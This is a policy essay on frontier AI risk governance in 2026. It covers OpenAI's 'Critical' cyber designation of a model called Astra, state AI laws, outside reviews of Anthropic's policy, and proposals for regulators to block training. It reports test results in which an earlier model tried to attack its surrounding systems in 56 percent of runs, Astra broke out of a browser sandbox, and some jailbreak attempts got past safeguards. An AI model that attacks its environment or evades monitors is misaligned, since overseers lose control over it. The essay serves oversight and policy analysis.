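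OpenAI had two reasons for caution that summer, Astra and a July security incident involving different OpenAI models, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). After the incident, it paused certain training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it tightened network controls and monitoring. It then resumed smaller-scale work but kept a large training run for future versions of Astra on hold until 28 August. In September it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

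On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra Critical, 25 days after announcing that the model might be at that level. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on such systems when given only a general goal.

OpenAI based its decision on automated tests and experts' assessments. Astra scored 100 percent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws, made public more recently, in the software that Chrome uses to run web pages' code. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and used two previously unknown flaws. In the experts' assessment, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands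 on the host computer.

OpenAI's finding about Astra was more informative than Anthropic's 2025 decision about Claude Opus 4. Both companies took precautions because they couldn't rule out a capability, but OpenAI later determined that Astra had the capability. The finding is more believable because it was inconvenient for a company about to sell the model.

In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. It had trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests and had added monitors that could stop the model if it seemed to be acting without authorization. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the model's rules, Astra refused 91.5 percent of them, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in 12 got past Astra's own training, although other filters might have caught it.

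OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack the systems around it when given a very hard hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test, ran it in a simulated environment and decided how much it proved.

The release began two days after the designation, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to more people who defend computer systems. Ordinary users got a more restricted version. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

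The Critical designation therefore didn't mean that OpenAI would keep Astra to itself. OpenAI doesn't name the person or committee that made the designation or judged the model's safeguards sufficient. Outsiders can read the evidence the company chose to publish, but they can't tell whether the Safety Advisory Group agreed or whether any board member asked for more time.

### Laws that enforce a company's own policy

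California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. The law doesn't specify the thresholds or safeguards, so each developer sets its own. Developers must also send the state regular reports on catastrophic risk, which GovAI considers broadly similar to Anthropic's Risk Reports.

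Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and meets its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. California's power to make a company follow its framework therefore probably doesn't extend to everything in the better-known policy. Nathan Calvin, an advocate for stricter AI laws, objected that the compliance document was weaker and had no binding provisions on models that the company uses internally. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) covers Calvin's criticisms and the reply from Amodei, who pointed to costly steps such as supporting SB 53 and delaying a model. Those steps are evidence of the company's intentions, but they don't address what a court could enforce.

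New York's RAISE Act, which also covers the largest developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that develop the most capable models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how they can meet those duties. The code's safety chapter asks developers to report on their models' risks.

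GovAI counts 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. It describes such frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and Europe. Lawmakers have made some of the companies' promises harder to break, but the companies still write them.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. But it is voluntary, so a company that ignored its auditor would face no penalty beyond embarrassment.

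### Auditors and outside reviewers

Under Anthropic's policy, an outside reviewer checks about once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures. The reviewer doesn't assess whether the safeguards work. Similarly, the Navy's check of the measures on USS Cole didn't settle whether those measures worked.

Anthropic's own 2024 review found several lapses. One round of tests was three days late, and some others lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, which is plausible for the three-day delay. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter one had led to rushed work. That explanation is reasonable, but Anthropic should expect people to want an independent review when it extends a deadline it has missed.

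Since February 2026 Anthropic has also graded itself on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it doesn't treat as hard commitments. One goal was to get better at finding ways around its own filters than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as completed on 6 October, almost three months early, after the company compared an automated system with the outsiders' findings from April to September. Anthropic deserves credit for setting a goal specific enough to miss, but it also decided for itself whether it had met that goal.

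Anthropic's policy requires a stricter review when a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewers see a nearly complete version and publish their comments. They can't have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff. Anthropic selects them with the Trust's approval.

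METR's review of the August 2026 report shows what an outsider with access can add. Anthropic had written publicly that AI progress was accelerating by less than a factor of two, the level at which it would consider the threshold met. METR had seen the complete version and, according to Zinner, calculated from Anthropic's figures that the factor was 1.97. A reader of the public report could easily have imagined a much lower number. METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

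When Anthropic declared the threshold met in November, it relied partly on forecasts. METR couldn't make some of Anthropic's forecasts public because they are confidential. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't specify in its filing which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. An outside reviewer has much less to check when a decision depends on a forecast than when it depends on figures the company already has.

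### Proposals for government control

Amodei has proposed that governments take over part of the decision. Under the legislation he called for in November 2026, developers would have to assess the risks before they train a new model or start using it internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if they found the risk unacceptable, Mathur reports, so a developer would no longer make the final decision about its own safeguards.

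How much this would change depends on how strong the evidence for a block has to be. A draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress earlier in the autumn would have required extremely strong evidence, in Calvin's reading, and would have overridden much of the states' legislation. Anthropic itself was unsure about Opus 4, so a regulator would have struggled to prove that the model was dangerous. The regulator would have had a much easier case if it could act when a developer failed to show that a model was safe.

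Under Amodei's plan, a regulator would rule on one company's model at a time. With a national alert level like DEFCON, an official would instead order every developer to carry out measures prepared in advance. Anthropic came somewhat closer to a graded scale in February 2026, when it set a goal of publishing proposals for a "regulatory ladder", a set of government policies that become stricter as the risk grows. In describing the goal, Anthropic didn't specify who would decide when to move up a rung or what companies would have to do on each one.

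The pauses of 2026 suggest some measures an official could order, such as stopping certain training runs, restricting network access and limiting who can use a model's most dangerous abilities. A single order for all the companies would be harder to write, because their levels refer to different things. If an official told Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to "go up one level", each would respond differently. The Joint Chiefs would have had much the same problem with their commands before 1959.
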